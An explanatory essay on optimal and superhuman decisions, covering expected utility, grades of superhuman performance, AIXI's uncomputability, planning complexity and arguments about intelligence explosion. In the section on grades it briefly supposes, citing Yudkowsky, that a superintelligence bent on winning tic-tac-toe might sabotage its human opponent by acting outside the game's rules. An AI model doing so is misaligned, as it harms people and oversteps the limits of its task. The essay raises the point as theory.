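# Optimal and superhuman decisions: what can be computed, and what it means for advanced AI

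## What do "optimal" and "superhuman" mean?

An optimal decision serves the decision-maker's goal at least as well as any other available decision. A superhuman decision is better than any that a human would have made. Decision theory, economics and computer science all study optimal decisions, mostly as an ideal, because finding one usually takes more computation than anyone has. Superhuman decisions are now common in chess, Go and a growing number of other tasks. People discussing advanced artificial intelligence often conflate the two, first describing a machine as much smarter than humans and then assuming it never makes a mistake. But a proof that optimal decisions are unattainable does not show that superhuman ones are, and an argument about a perfect agent may fail for a machine that is only better than people.

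### The parts of a decision problem

Take a delivery driver who has 12 addresses to visit and wants to drive as few kilometres as possible. The driver can take the addresses in any order, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 possible orders. The best human planner comes up with a route of 112 km. A routing program comes up with one of 101 km. The shortest route there is measures 100 km. (The distances are imaginary. The number of orders is real, and still small enough for a computer to try them all, so somebody could actually know that 100 km is the minimum.)

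Theorists call whoever or whatever decides the *agent*. Its *actions* are the options open to it, here the possible orders. An *outcome* is what comes of an action, here the distance the driver has covered by the end of the day. *Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights; for this driver it can simply be the distance with a minus sign in front. *Beliefs* are the probabilities that the agent gives to the various ways the world might be, for instance to a road being closed. The *expected utility* of an action *a* combines the last two:

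E[U | a] = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

The sum covers every way *w* the world might turn out, with each utility weighted by the probability of *w* if the agent does *a*.

Suppose that the 100 km route crosses a bridge late in the morning, and that a closure would add 15 km. Another order, 104 km long, crosses the same bridge at dawn, before any trouble could start. If the driver thinks a closure has a 20% chance, the shorter route has an expected length of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 115 = 103 km, so it is still the better choice. At 30%, its expected length is 104.5 km, and the driver should take the longer route, which becomes the better choice above about 27%. The best choice depends on the driver's beliefs, even though the map and the goal stay the same.

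Most agents keep observing and making choices as their situation changes. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in every situation it may meet. For example, a driver's policy might be to drive the 100 km order, but to take the ring road if the radio reports a closure before the fourth stop. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook describes an agent's behaviour this way, as a table with an action for every possible history of what the agent has perceived. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

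Whether a decision is optimal depends on the goal, the available actions and the information the decision-maker has. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no other robot has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every move, the same robot does badly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares when it should stop. If it is instead rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. Similarly, the 100 km delivery route is optimal for a driver who has one van and wants to drive the shortest distance, but it may be a poor choice for a driver who wants to avoid late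 parcels or can ask a colleague to take three of the stops.

### Three senses of "best action"

One morning the driver sets out on the 100 km route. At eleven a lorry overturns on the bridge, which nobody could have foreseen, and the detour increases the day's total to 115 km. If the driver had followed the 104 km order, the van would have crossed the bridge hours before the accident, and that route would have been the shortest of all 479,001,600 orders that day.

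That makes the 104 km order the *hindsight-best action*, which would have turned out best whether or not anyone could have known it. The 100 km order was still the *best action on the evidence*, which has the highest expected value given what the driver knew, leaving aside the effort of working it out. This is what theorists normally mean by an optimal decision. The program's 101 km route was the best action it found, and the 112 km route was the best the human planner found.

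The human's route might also have crossed the bridge before the crash. A driver who followed it would then have got home after 112 km, 3 km less than a driver who followed the optimal plan. That is no reason to trust the human planner over the optimal plan tomorrow, because a single result is weak evidence of how good a decision was, and the 12 km difference shows only over many days of driving.

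*Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts to cross, and dies when a cargo door falls on him from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational. To build an agent that always does what turns out best, its designers would have to know the future. But gathering information is itself an action, so the standard of rationality applies to it too. Ignorance does not excuse someone who steps into a busy road without looking, since looking first had the higher expected value, or a driver who left the traffic radio off.

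The best action on the evidence can fall short of the hindsight-best action because information is missing. A faster computer helps only to the extent that it extracts more from the evidence or brings in new evidence. This gap can be very wide in a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The action actually found can be worse still if the program doesn't do enough computation, as when it missed the last kilometre even though everything it needed to find it was already on its map. Under a further standard, bounded optimality, the optimal program is the best one that the machine can run, given its limits.

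### Grades of performance

The word "superhuman" compares the program with people. If a planner who could reach 100.5 km appeared tomorrow, the program would stop being superhuman, even though its routes and the optimum of 100 km would be unchanged. The comparison also shifts as people get better tools. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats this as a real difficulty for any definition of this kind. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligent machine at any task by building one and giving it the task. The report therefore requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

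Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry last updated in 2016, sorts a machine's performance within a domain into five grades:

- Optimal: no improvement is possible.
- Strongly superhuman: well ahead of every human.
- Weakly superhuman: usually ahead of everyone, and always ahead of most people.
- Par-human: roughly level with most people, with some strengths and some weak spots.
- Subhuman: behind most people.

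Four of these grades compare a decision with what people can do, but the top one, optimal, does not, so a decision can be optimal without being superhuman. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and two careful players always draw. A superintelligence would play optimally and still fail to beat a competent child. The routing program's 101 km route, by contrast, is superhuman but not optimal.

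Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe against a person might sabotage its opponent. The rules only allow players to mark one of nine squares, but a player in the real world can do many other things. A strategy that is optimal among the legal moves may not be optimal once those other actions are included.

How superhuman a machine can become depends on the headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible one. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki on mathematics and AI alignment, gives a longer version of the scale and reserves "strongly superhuman" for two situations. In one, the headroom is very large, as in arithmetic, where a computer can be billions of times faster. In the other, the domain is so rich that people cannot see how the machine is winning; the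 entry cites computer Go in 2017 as showing the first signs of this. Knowing the optimum is useful even when no machine reaches it, because it can rule out strongly superhuman performance. No planner can beat the best human's 112 km by more than the headroom of 12 km, and the program already beats it by 11 km.

### Efficiency relative to humans

An agent is *efficient relative to humans* if no human can predictably improve on its estimates or its plans. This standard is stricter than "better than people" but looser than "impossible to improve on", and it matters a good deal in arguments about AI. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* treats estimates and plans separately.

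An efficient estimate can be wrong, but not in a direction that people can predict. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high. The idea is modeled on the stock market. Share prices in heavily traded companies are often badly off, as later crashes show, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict which of them will move by 10% over the coming month. Someone who claims to have spotted such an error is probably mistaken.

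Yudkowsky states the idea for plans as a test. Suppose someone predicts that a superintelligence with utility function U will follow policy π₀. If a listener can think of a policy π₁ that, as far as anyone can see, has higher expected utility (E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]), the prediction is probably false. The superintelligence might not choose π₁ either, since there may be an even better policy that nobody has thought of. Arbital notes that if it does choose π₀, either π₁ had a hidden flaw or π₀ had a hidden merit.

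An optimal policy is at least as good as every policy open to the agent, while an efficient one only has to be at least as good as those that people can come up with, which is a far smaller set. If every planner in the world studies the 101 km route and none can shorten it, the program is efficient relative to them on this problem, even though its route is a kilometre longer than the best one. Anybody with a map could confirm that the 100 km route is shorter if shown it, but none of them can find it themselves.

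An optimal plan is always efficient in this sense, provided that the people and the machine have the same information. A dispatcher who has just heard about the crash can improve on a plan that was optimal given the map alone. Superhuman performance, however, does not guarantee efficiency. The program could beat every human by 11 km on average and still send the van through a pedestrian street on market days, a mistake any local could correct. Arbital likewise allows that a machine whose play astonishes masters may occasionally make a move they can see is wrong.

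Chess programs seem to have passed through this stage. Arbital says that when they were already far better than any human, their apparent blunders could still be real ones. Its companion entry puts them somewhere near efficiency by 2016, because teams of a human and a program had begun to lose to programs playing alone. That evidence is thin, and the entry includes a request for a citation. Still, when a modern program makes a move that looks strange to an ordinary player, the player has misjudged the position.

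Arbital argues that a machine that was superhuman at everything would also be efficient, because any line of thought that lets a person predict the machine's error is open to the machine too, which can then correct the error. This is plausible, but it assumes that the machine can consider every hypothesis and strategy that people can, which winning on average does not establish. In the comments under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way. The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defended the idea as a short answer to anyone who credits a machine with great intelligence and then predicts that it will miss something obvious.

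### Definitions of superintelligence

The best-known definitions of a superintelligent machine all compare it with people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. For this, the machine would only have to be better than people at designing machines, not perfect at it.

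Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people "in practically every field", and counted wisdom, social ability and creative work in science among those fields. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. Arbital excludes corporations because they are not efficient, since a firm's share price often jumps when it finally drops a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years. Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

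Read literally, Good's definition excludes every machine, because nothing can far surpass a careful human at tic-tac-toe. Bostrom's words "practically" and "virtually" allow for such exceptions. Yudkowsky addresses them explicitly by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Even this definition requires optimality only where humans already perform too well to be far surpassed.

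Bostrom uses the optimum separately, as a standard for judging approximations. A text box in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an ideal agent that gives a probability to every possible world, eliminates the worlds that its observations exclude, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody can build this agent, because there are too many possibilities to compute. Even a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, which is more than all the computations that Bostrom expects the observable universe ever to perform.

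Genewein and colleagues place superhuman and optimal systems on the same scale of intelligence. They measure intelligence by average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. A superintelligence scores much higher on this scale than a system about as capable as the median human. Universal AI is the agent that by definition gets the highest possible score. No computer can run it, so every superintelligence we build will fall short of it.

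## How hard is it to compute an optimal decision?

The universal AI at the top of Genewein and colleagues' scale is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, one of their co-authors, defined exactly in 2000. The definition specifies optimal decisions for an agent that knows nothing about its world beforehand, but no computer can compute them. Planning is easier for an agent that already knows how its world works, but how much easier depends on what it can see and whether it has to coordinate with others. Some of these planning problems are still impossible for any program to solve, while a laptop can solve others in less than a second.

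### AIXI in words and symbols

Unlimited computing power would not be enough to produce a perfect agent. It would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve the problem of driving a car, as Hutter (2003) observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The rules of chess define the problem completely, but nobody has a complete description of how roads and other drivers behave.

AIXI gets around this by treating the whole world as an unknown computer program. In each cycle the agent sends out an action *a* and gets back a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a number *r*, the reward. The agent wants the largest possible total reward by the last cycle, *m*. It considers every program that could be running the world and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program a weight of about a millionth, which is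 a numerical version of Occam's razor. In cycle *k*, AIXI picks the action

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_eₖ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that output exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen drop out, which is how AIXI learns. The total measures how plausible a particular future is, and the formula multiplies it by the reward in that future. The alternating Σ and max operators then work backwards from the last cycle. Each Σ averages over the percepts the world might return, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then.

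AIXI considers every explanation that fits the past, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will keep choosing optimally afterwards.

### Why no computer can run it

Even the sum over programs is hard to compute. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept, and because of Turing's halting problem, there is no general method for telling them apart from programs that are merely slow. A computer can keep adding weights to the sum, but it has no way to determine whether the sum is complete.

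Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove the point in a different way. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, someone could write a second program, an environment that runs a copy of AIXI to predict its next action. This environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives the full reward of 1 in every cycle once the agent does anything else.

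AIXI considers every program, so it gives this environment some weight *w* greater than zero. AIXI gradually learns to predict that its behaviour always earns a reward of zero, so the reward it expects from continuing the pattern eventually falls below *w*. But breaking the pattern is worth at least *w*, because this environment has fitted everything so far and would now give a reward of 1 forever. An agent that maximises reward would therefore break the pattern, but AIXI cannot, because the pattern is whatever AIXI does. This contradiction shows that there is no such program.

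### How far AIXI is out of reach

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is *limit computable* if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if no one can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Hutter's original AIXI, which has an infinite horizon, is not limit computable.

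Ties are part of the reason. If two actions differ in value, computing enough decimal places will reveal the difference, but if their values are equal, computing more decimal places will never confirm that they are. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

The other cause of the difficulty is the definition of value, which counts only the rewards in futures that never end. For example, an agent might have to choose between two buttons. The first gives a reward of 1 and then the world stops. The second gives a reward of 0.001, followed by an eternity without further reward. An agent that follows the original definition presses the second button. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count every reward the agent receives. With this change and the margin ε, they obtained a limit-computable version of AIXI.

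It is still not computable in the ordinary sense for some choices of the universal computer that runs the programs. With those choices, anyone who had a policy within 1/9 of the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could use it to solve the halting problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends reflective AIXI, a variant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Reflective AIXI also has an algorithm that improves the longer it runs, and it also assumes an agent with unlimited computation.

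Hutter's own remedy was AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates its future reward. AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate among the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. By Hutter's measure, it outperforms every other agent within the same limits. A computer could run it, but it would need on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle. For programs of 1,000 bits, the equivalent of about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is roughly 10^301.

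A perfect agent can be impossible to compute even when an ordinary program could be nearly perfect. If an agent discounts future rewards, all the rewards after some number of cycles are together worth almost nothing. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to a late enough cycle would therefore score within any chosen margin of AIXI. The table is finite, so a simple program can store it and look up each action, but nobody has a general method for working out the entries.

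### AIXI is only as good as its prior

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before it has seen anything. AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs, which depends on the programming language. A world that takes 20 bits to describe in one language may take 200 in another.

For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice of programming language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter found that no such bound holds for an agent that acts. For any policy a computer can follow, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that keeps the agent on that policy. If the policy is to do nothing, the prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever after any other action. An AIXI agent with this prior does nothing, as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. A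 predictor learns the right answer even when it guesses wrong, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took. This agent therefore never discovers its mistake, because what it sees while doing nothing is the same whether or not other actions would really end its rewards.

If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will stick to the dogma and do worse than random guessing. Another prior makes all policies equally good for an AIXI with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter prove that, on a fixed scale of intelligence like that of Genewein and colleagues, an AIXI with a bad prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, with a suitable choice of scale, a machine that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

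Leike and Hutter concede that these priors are unnatural, but it is difficult to exclude them by a general rule. An obvious rule is to allow only languages that are easy to translate to and from an ordinary one, but the bad language passes this test when the dogma is simple. If the threshold for the reward that keeps the agent obedient is 1/1,000, programs in the ordinary language need only 10 extra bits to run in the bad one. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural for this purpose.

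The result removes the guarantee that AIXI would behave well whatever programming language it uses, but it does not show that AIXI would behave foolishly with an ordinary one. AIXI is optimal relative to its prior, just as the delivery driver's best route depended on how likely the driver thought the bridge was to close.

### Known worlds without a deadline

AIXI has to consider every possible world. But Leike and Hutter show that if an agent already knows the rules of its world and discounts the future in a computable way, an ordinary program can compute a policy as close to optimal as desired. The program only has to plan ahead until the remaining rewards are too small to matter.

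Without discounting or a deadline, complete knowledge of the rules may not be enough to compute an optimal decision. For example, a robot with no working sensors is somewhere in a building. It is given an exact map and the rate at which its wheels slip, and we want to know whether some sequence of moves would bring it to its charging dock with a probability above 90%. A program can try every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. If a good enough sequence exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program may search forever, and there is no general way to detect that none exists.

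Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that such problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no program answers all of them correctly. Their proof covers agents that see part of their surroundings and agents that see nothing. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, also credit them with showing that, over an infinite horizon, even finding a plan guaranteed to achieve a fixed fraction of the best value can be uncomputable.

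A deadline makes all these problems computable, because the number of possible plans becomes finite. The only remaining difficulty is how much computation they require.

### Complexity classes

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with *n*, the size of the input. Time is *polynomial* if a fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n⁴, bounds it. The classes that matter for planning are these:

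- P: problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- NP: problems with a yes-or-no answer, where a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a delivery route of at most 101 km?" belongs here, since anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route.
- PSPACE: problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME, or EXP: problems that a program can solve in exponential time, such as 2^n steps.
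- NEXP: like NP, but the proposed proof can be exponentially long, and checking it can take exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. For example, PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because 20 bits of memory have only 1,048,576 possible contents, so a program that runs for more steps than that must be repeating itself. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give fast methods for every problem in the class.

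Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and notes that problems can turn out to be easier than they looked. Testing whether a number is prime, for example, was not known to be in P until 2002. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP itself.

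Many sharper estimates of running time relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Under ETH, the worst-case time to solve it grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted it for years, told AFP he felt vindicated, while Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed it, said he would rather have shaken the hand of a human discoverer (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard).

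The new algorithms are still a long way from polynomial time. They make the exponent grow more slowly than *n*, but *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that they do not reduce it by a fixed power, say from *n* to n^0.9. The Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, an older and weaker conjecture, states only that such a reduction is impossible. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) describes the hypothesis as still plausible.

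Only some hardness results depend on an unproved assumption. Proving that a problem is hard for NP or PSPACE rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if that class is larger than P, which nobody has proved. Problems that are hard for EXPTIME or NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, because both classes are known to be larger than P.

### When the agent sees everything

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose rules it knows. At each step, the agent sees which *state* the world is in and picks an action. The state and action together determine the agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The history does not matter, since the current state contains everything relevant to the future.

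*Dynamic programming* solves these problems by working backwards. With one step left, the program finds the best action in each state by comparing the immediate rewards. With two steps left, it adds the value of the state that each action leads to, which it has just computed. It continues this way back to the start. For each time step, state and action, it has to average over the possible next states. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) notes that this takes around K⁴ operations if the numbers of states, actions and time steps are each at most *K*. MDP planning is therefore in P. It is also complete for P, which theorists generally take to mean that using many processors in parallel would not speed it up dramatically.

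The delivery round fits this model. The state is the set of addresses already visited and the van's current address. With 12 addresses, there are 24,576 possible states from the first stop onwards. A program that works backwards through them finds the 100 km route without checking all 479,001,600 orders one by one.

But each new element of the problem multiplies the number of states. Each extra address more than doubles it, so 50 addresses give about 28 million billion states. The robot vacuum cleaner has eight states with two squares (two positions times four patterns of dirt) and more than 32 billion with 30 squares, although the rules would still fit on half a page.

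A method that is polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the length of the description. Lusena and colleagues show that when a compact network of variables describes the MDP, finding a policy within a constant of the best value is EXP-hard, so provably no polynomial-time method exists. The agent in these problems knows all the rules and observes the full state, so the difficulty comes only from the number of states.

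Board games show the same effect. Chess on an *n* by *n* board, with no limit on game length, is EXPTIME-complete, and so is Go under Japanese rules. Both players see the whole board, but the number of positions grows exponentially with its area. These theorems are about boards of growing size and don't directly apply to the 8 by 8 board.

### When the agent sees only part of the world

In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only a clue about the state. Dobson and colleagues give the example of deciding when to feed a baby. Parents cannot observe hunger directly, so they infer it from the baby's mood and the time since the last feed.

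A single observation rarely reveals the state, so the agent may have to consider everything it has seen and done so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The agent can condense a history into a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state, without losing any relevant information. But beliefs vary continuously, and the number of points in a grid of beliefs fine enough to plan on grows exponentially with the number of states.

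Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that POMDP planning with a deadline is PSPACE-complete, provided the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The agent's choices alternate with the clues it receives, so a program can follow one line of choices and clues to the end, note its value, go back a step and try the next, keeping only the current line in memory. But it has to visit exponentially many lines, and if P differs from PSPACE, no method solves every case in polynomial time.

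Finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the agent has no memory and can react only to its latest observation. Even the best such policy often does worse than an agent with memory could.

### Several agents with separate information

Now suppose that two vans share the deliveries and their drivers cannot phone each other. Each driver sees different streets, and the best choice for one depends on what the other will do. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that planning for two or more agents with a common goal but separate observations is NEXP-complete, even though a single planner works out all their policies in advance. The problem provably has no polynomial-time method, and in the worst case it most likely takes doubly exponential time, on the order of 2^(2^n).

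The proof turns a floor-tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether an *n* by *n* floor can be tiled when only certain kinds of tile may lie next to each other. In the planning problem, each of two agents learns the position of a randomly chosen square, one bit at a time, and then names a tile for it without knowing which square the other agent saw. The team loses a point if the squares touch and the tiles are not allowed next to each other, if both agents saw the same square and named different tiles, or if an agent names the wrong tile for the top left corner.

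To be certain of never losing a point, both agents must use the same complete and correct tiling. A floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares has more than a million tiles, yet the agents need only 40 steps to learn their positions, so a short planning problem can contain a very large puzzle. A single agent that saw both squares could choose any two tiles that fit.

### Near-optimal plans can be hard too

For many problems, an approximate answer takes much less computation than an exact one. A driver who cannot compute the shortest route, of 100 km, may be happy with one of 101 km. But approximation does not make POMDPs easy in general. Lusena and colleagues showed that if P differs from PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can always achieve any fixed fraction of the best possible value, even 1%. For policies that react only to the latest observation, the same holds if P differs from NP, which is a stronger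 assumption because NP lies inside PSPACE. That assumption also rules out a polynomial-time method that always finds a policy of above-average value.

Deciding whether any of these simple policies earns more than zero is NP-complete. A method that guarantees at least 1% of the best value would earn more than zero whenever that is possible, so its result would answer the question.

Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers should choose between guaranteed speed and guaranteed quality. They add that a fast program may still find excellent plans for many POMDPs, since the theorems only rule out a fast method that does so for every POMDP.

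### Counting policies

People often say planning is hard because there are so many possible plans. Under partial observation, a policy must specify an action for every history of observations. An agent with 2 actions and 2 possible observations that acts 3 times needs one decision for the first step, 2 for the second (one for each possible observation), and 4 for the third. That makes 7 decisions with 2 options each, or 2⁷ = 128 possible policies.

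In general, with *A* actions, *O* observations and *T* steps, the number of policies is

A^((O^T − 1)/(O − 1))

A problem with 2 actions, 2 observations and 10 steps has 1,023 decisions and about 10^308 policies, too many to ever compare one by one. With 20 steps, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

But the number of policies does not prove that the problem is hard, because a good method need not compare them one by one. With 10 steps, the agent can face at most 349,525 situations, counting every sequence of its own actions and observations. What it should do in one of them does not depend on what it would have done in the others. An ordinary computer can therefore start from the last step and work backwards, choosing the better of two actions in each situation, and find the best of all 10^308 policies in moments.

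The gap can be even wider when the agent sees the state. An MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 time steps has 2^100 policies, roughly 10^30, but dynamic programming finds the best one with about 2,000 multiplications.

The count does show that trying every policy is hopeless. To prove that every other method is slow too, one has to show that a fast method would also solve another problem believed or known to be hard. The proof for the two agents uses the tiling puzzle in this way. The backwards method fails for them because neither agent can know what the other has seen, so what one should do in a situation depends on the other's whole policy. A decision can also be hard when there are few options, as in chess, where a player usually has only a few dozen legal moves.

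### Structure that makes planning easier

The hardness results for POMDPs cover the worst case, in which the state is hidden in whatever way makes planning hardest. Researchers have looked for conditions under which planning takes less computation. It helps if only a small range of beliefs can ever arise, or if old observations soon stop mattering, so that a short stretch of recent history is enough.

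Dobson and colleagues added a condition on the clues in November 2026. They call a POMDP *ρ-decodable* if the hidden state can be guessed correctly from the current clue alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If every clue could come from at most five states, picking one of the five at random gives ρ = 0.2. The condition does not restrict how the state changes, which is convenient in practice because parents cannot change how a baby gets hungry, but they can get better clues by measuring how much milk it drinks.

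For any fixed ρ, Dobson and colleagues' algorithm can find a policy within a chosen margin ε of the best in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). For an input of size 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 10^30 steps. That is far too many to run, but far fewer than the 10^301 steps that exponential growth (2^n) would give.

The method relies on repeated guesses eventually being right. With ρ = 0.2, the chance that 31 guesses are all wrong is below one in a thousand. If the planner could identify the last correct guess, it could discard everything before it and compute the current belief from the steps since. It can't, so it keeps a record of the most recent steps and, for each one, the probability that the last correct guess occurred there. Rounding these probabilities leaves a manageable number of cases for dynamic programming. The current belief may still depend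 on the distant past, but this compact summary is accurate enough.

How much this helps depends on ρ, because the exponent of the running time has ρ in its denominator. Guessing at random among *S* states is right with probability 1/*S*, so every POMDP is decodable with ρ of at least 1/*S*, but at ρ = 1/*S* the running time is exponential again. The condition is useful when ρ stays well above 1/*S* as the number of states grows. A planner can check this beforehand, since the largest possible ρ can be computed in polynomial time. Noah Golowich and colleagues had already achieved quasipolynomial time under a stricter condition, which they introduced in 2022, but the corresponding calculation for that condition is NP-hard.

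Golowich and colleagues had also argued that no algorithm could run much faster than quasipolynomial time, and their argument applies to decodable POMDPs too. But they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Since the hypothesis is now false, their argument no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for these problems.

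## Do the hardness results limit a real agent?

People have often taken hardness results to limit what AI could do. They argue that if planning and reasoning are intractable, a machine far more intelligent than humans would face the same limits and get only slightly further. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, used this argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued something similar about jobs. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote out the steps the argument needs and concluded that the main ones are questionable or false.

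### The complexity argument

In slightly condensed form, the steps are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when the task is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger task earns only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
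6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference too.

Naam applied this reasoning to the design of AI. Suppose that creating a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it can put in twice the effort, which is enough to create a mind of intelligence √2, or about 70% of the machine's own intelligence. Self-improvement would therefore soon stall.

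Gwern objects that the machine could copy itself, which would give it an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. Naam may have meant that each extra unit of computation produces a smaller improvement than the last. But then the machine can use more computation. And even if the improvements eventually stop, they may stop far above the human level.

### Ways round a hardness theorem

An agent that faces an NP-hard problem still has plenty of room, because it rarely needs the exact answer and never meets every instance.

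The delivery driver's problem, usually called the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible orders has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have solved an instance of that size exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. On a 100 km delivery round, that margin would be 47 metres. Both results are nearly twenty years old, so researchers can do more now.

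Researchers can tell how close a route is to optimal without knowing the optimal route, by proving that no route is shorter than a certain length. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes this for a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69 units, or 0.008%. In May 2004 they proved that Helsgaun's route was optimal. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, but a driver could have used the route 14 months before the proof was finished.

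Planning programs have had similar success with SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. They can translate a planning problem into SAT by using one variable for each possible fact, such as "truck 3 is at the depot at step 12". Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planner solved a benchmark problem with 19.89 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. The number of possible settings of those variables has almost 6 million digits.

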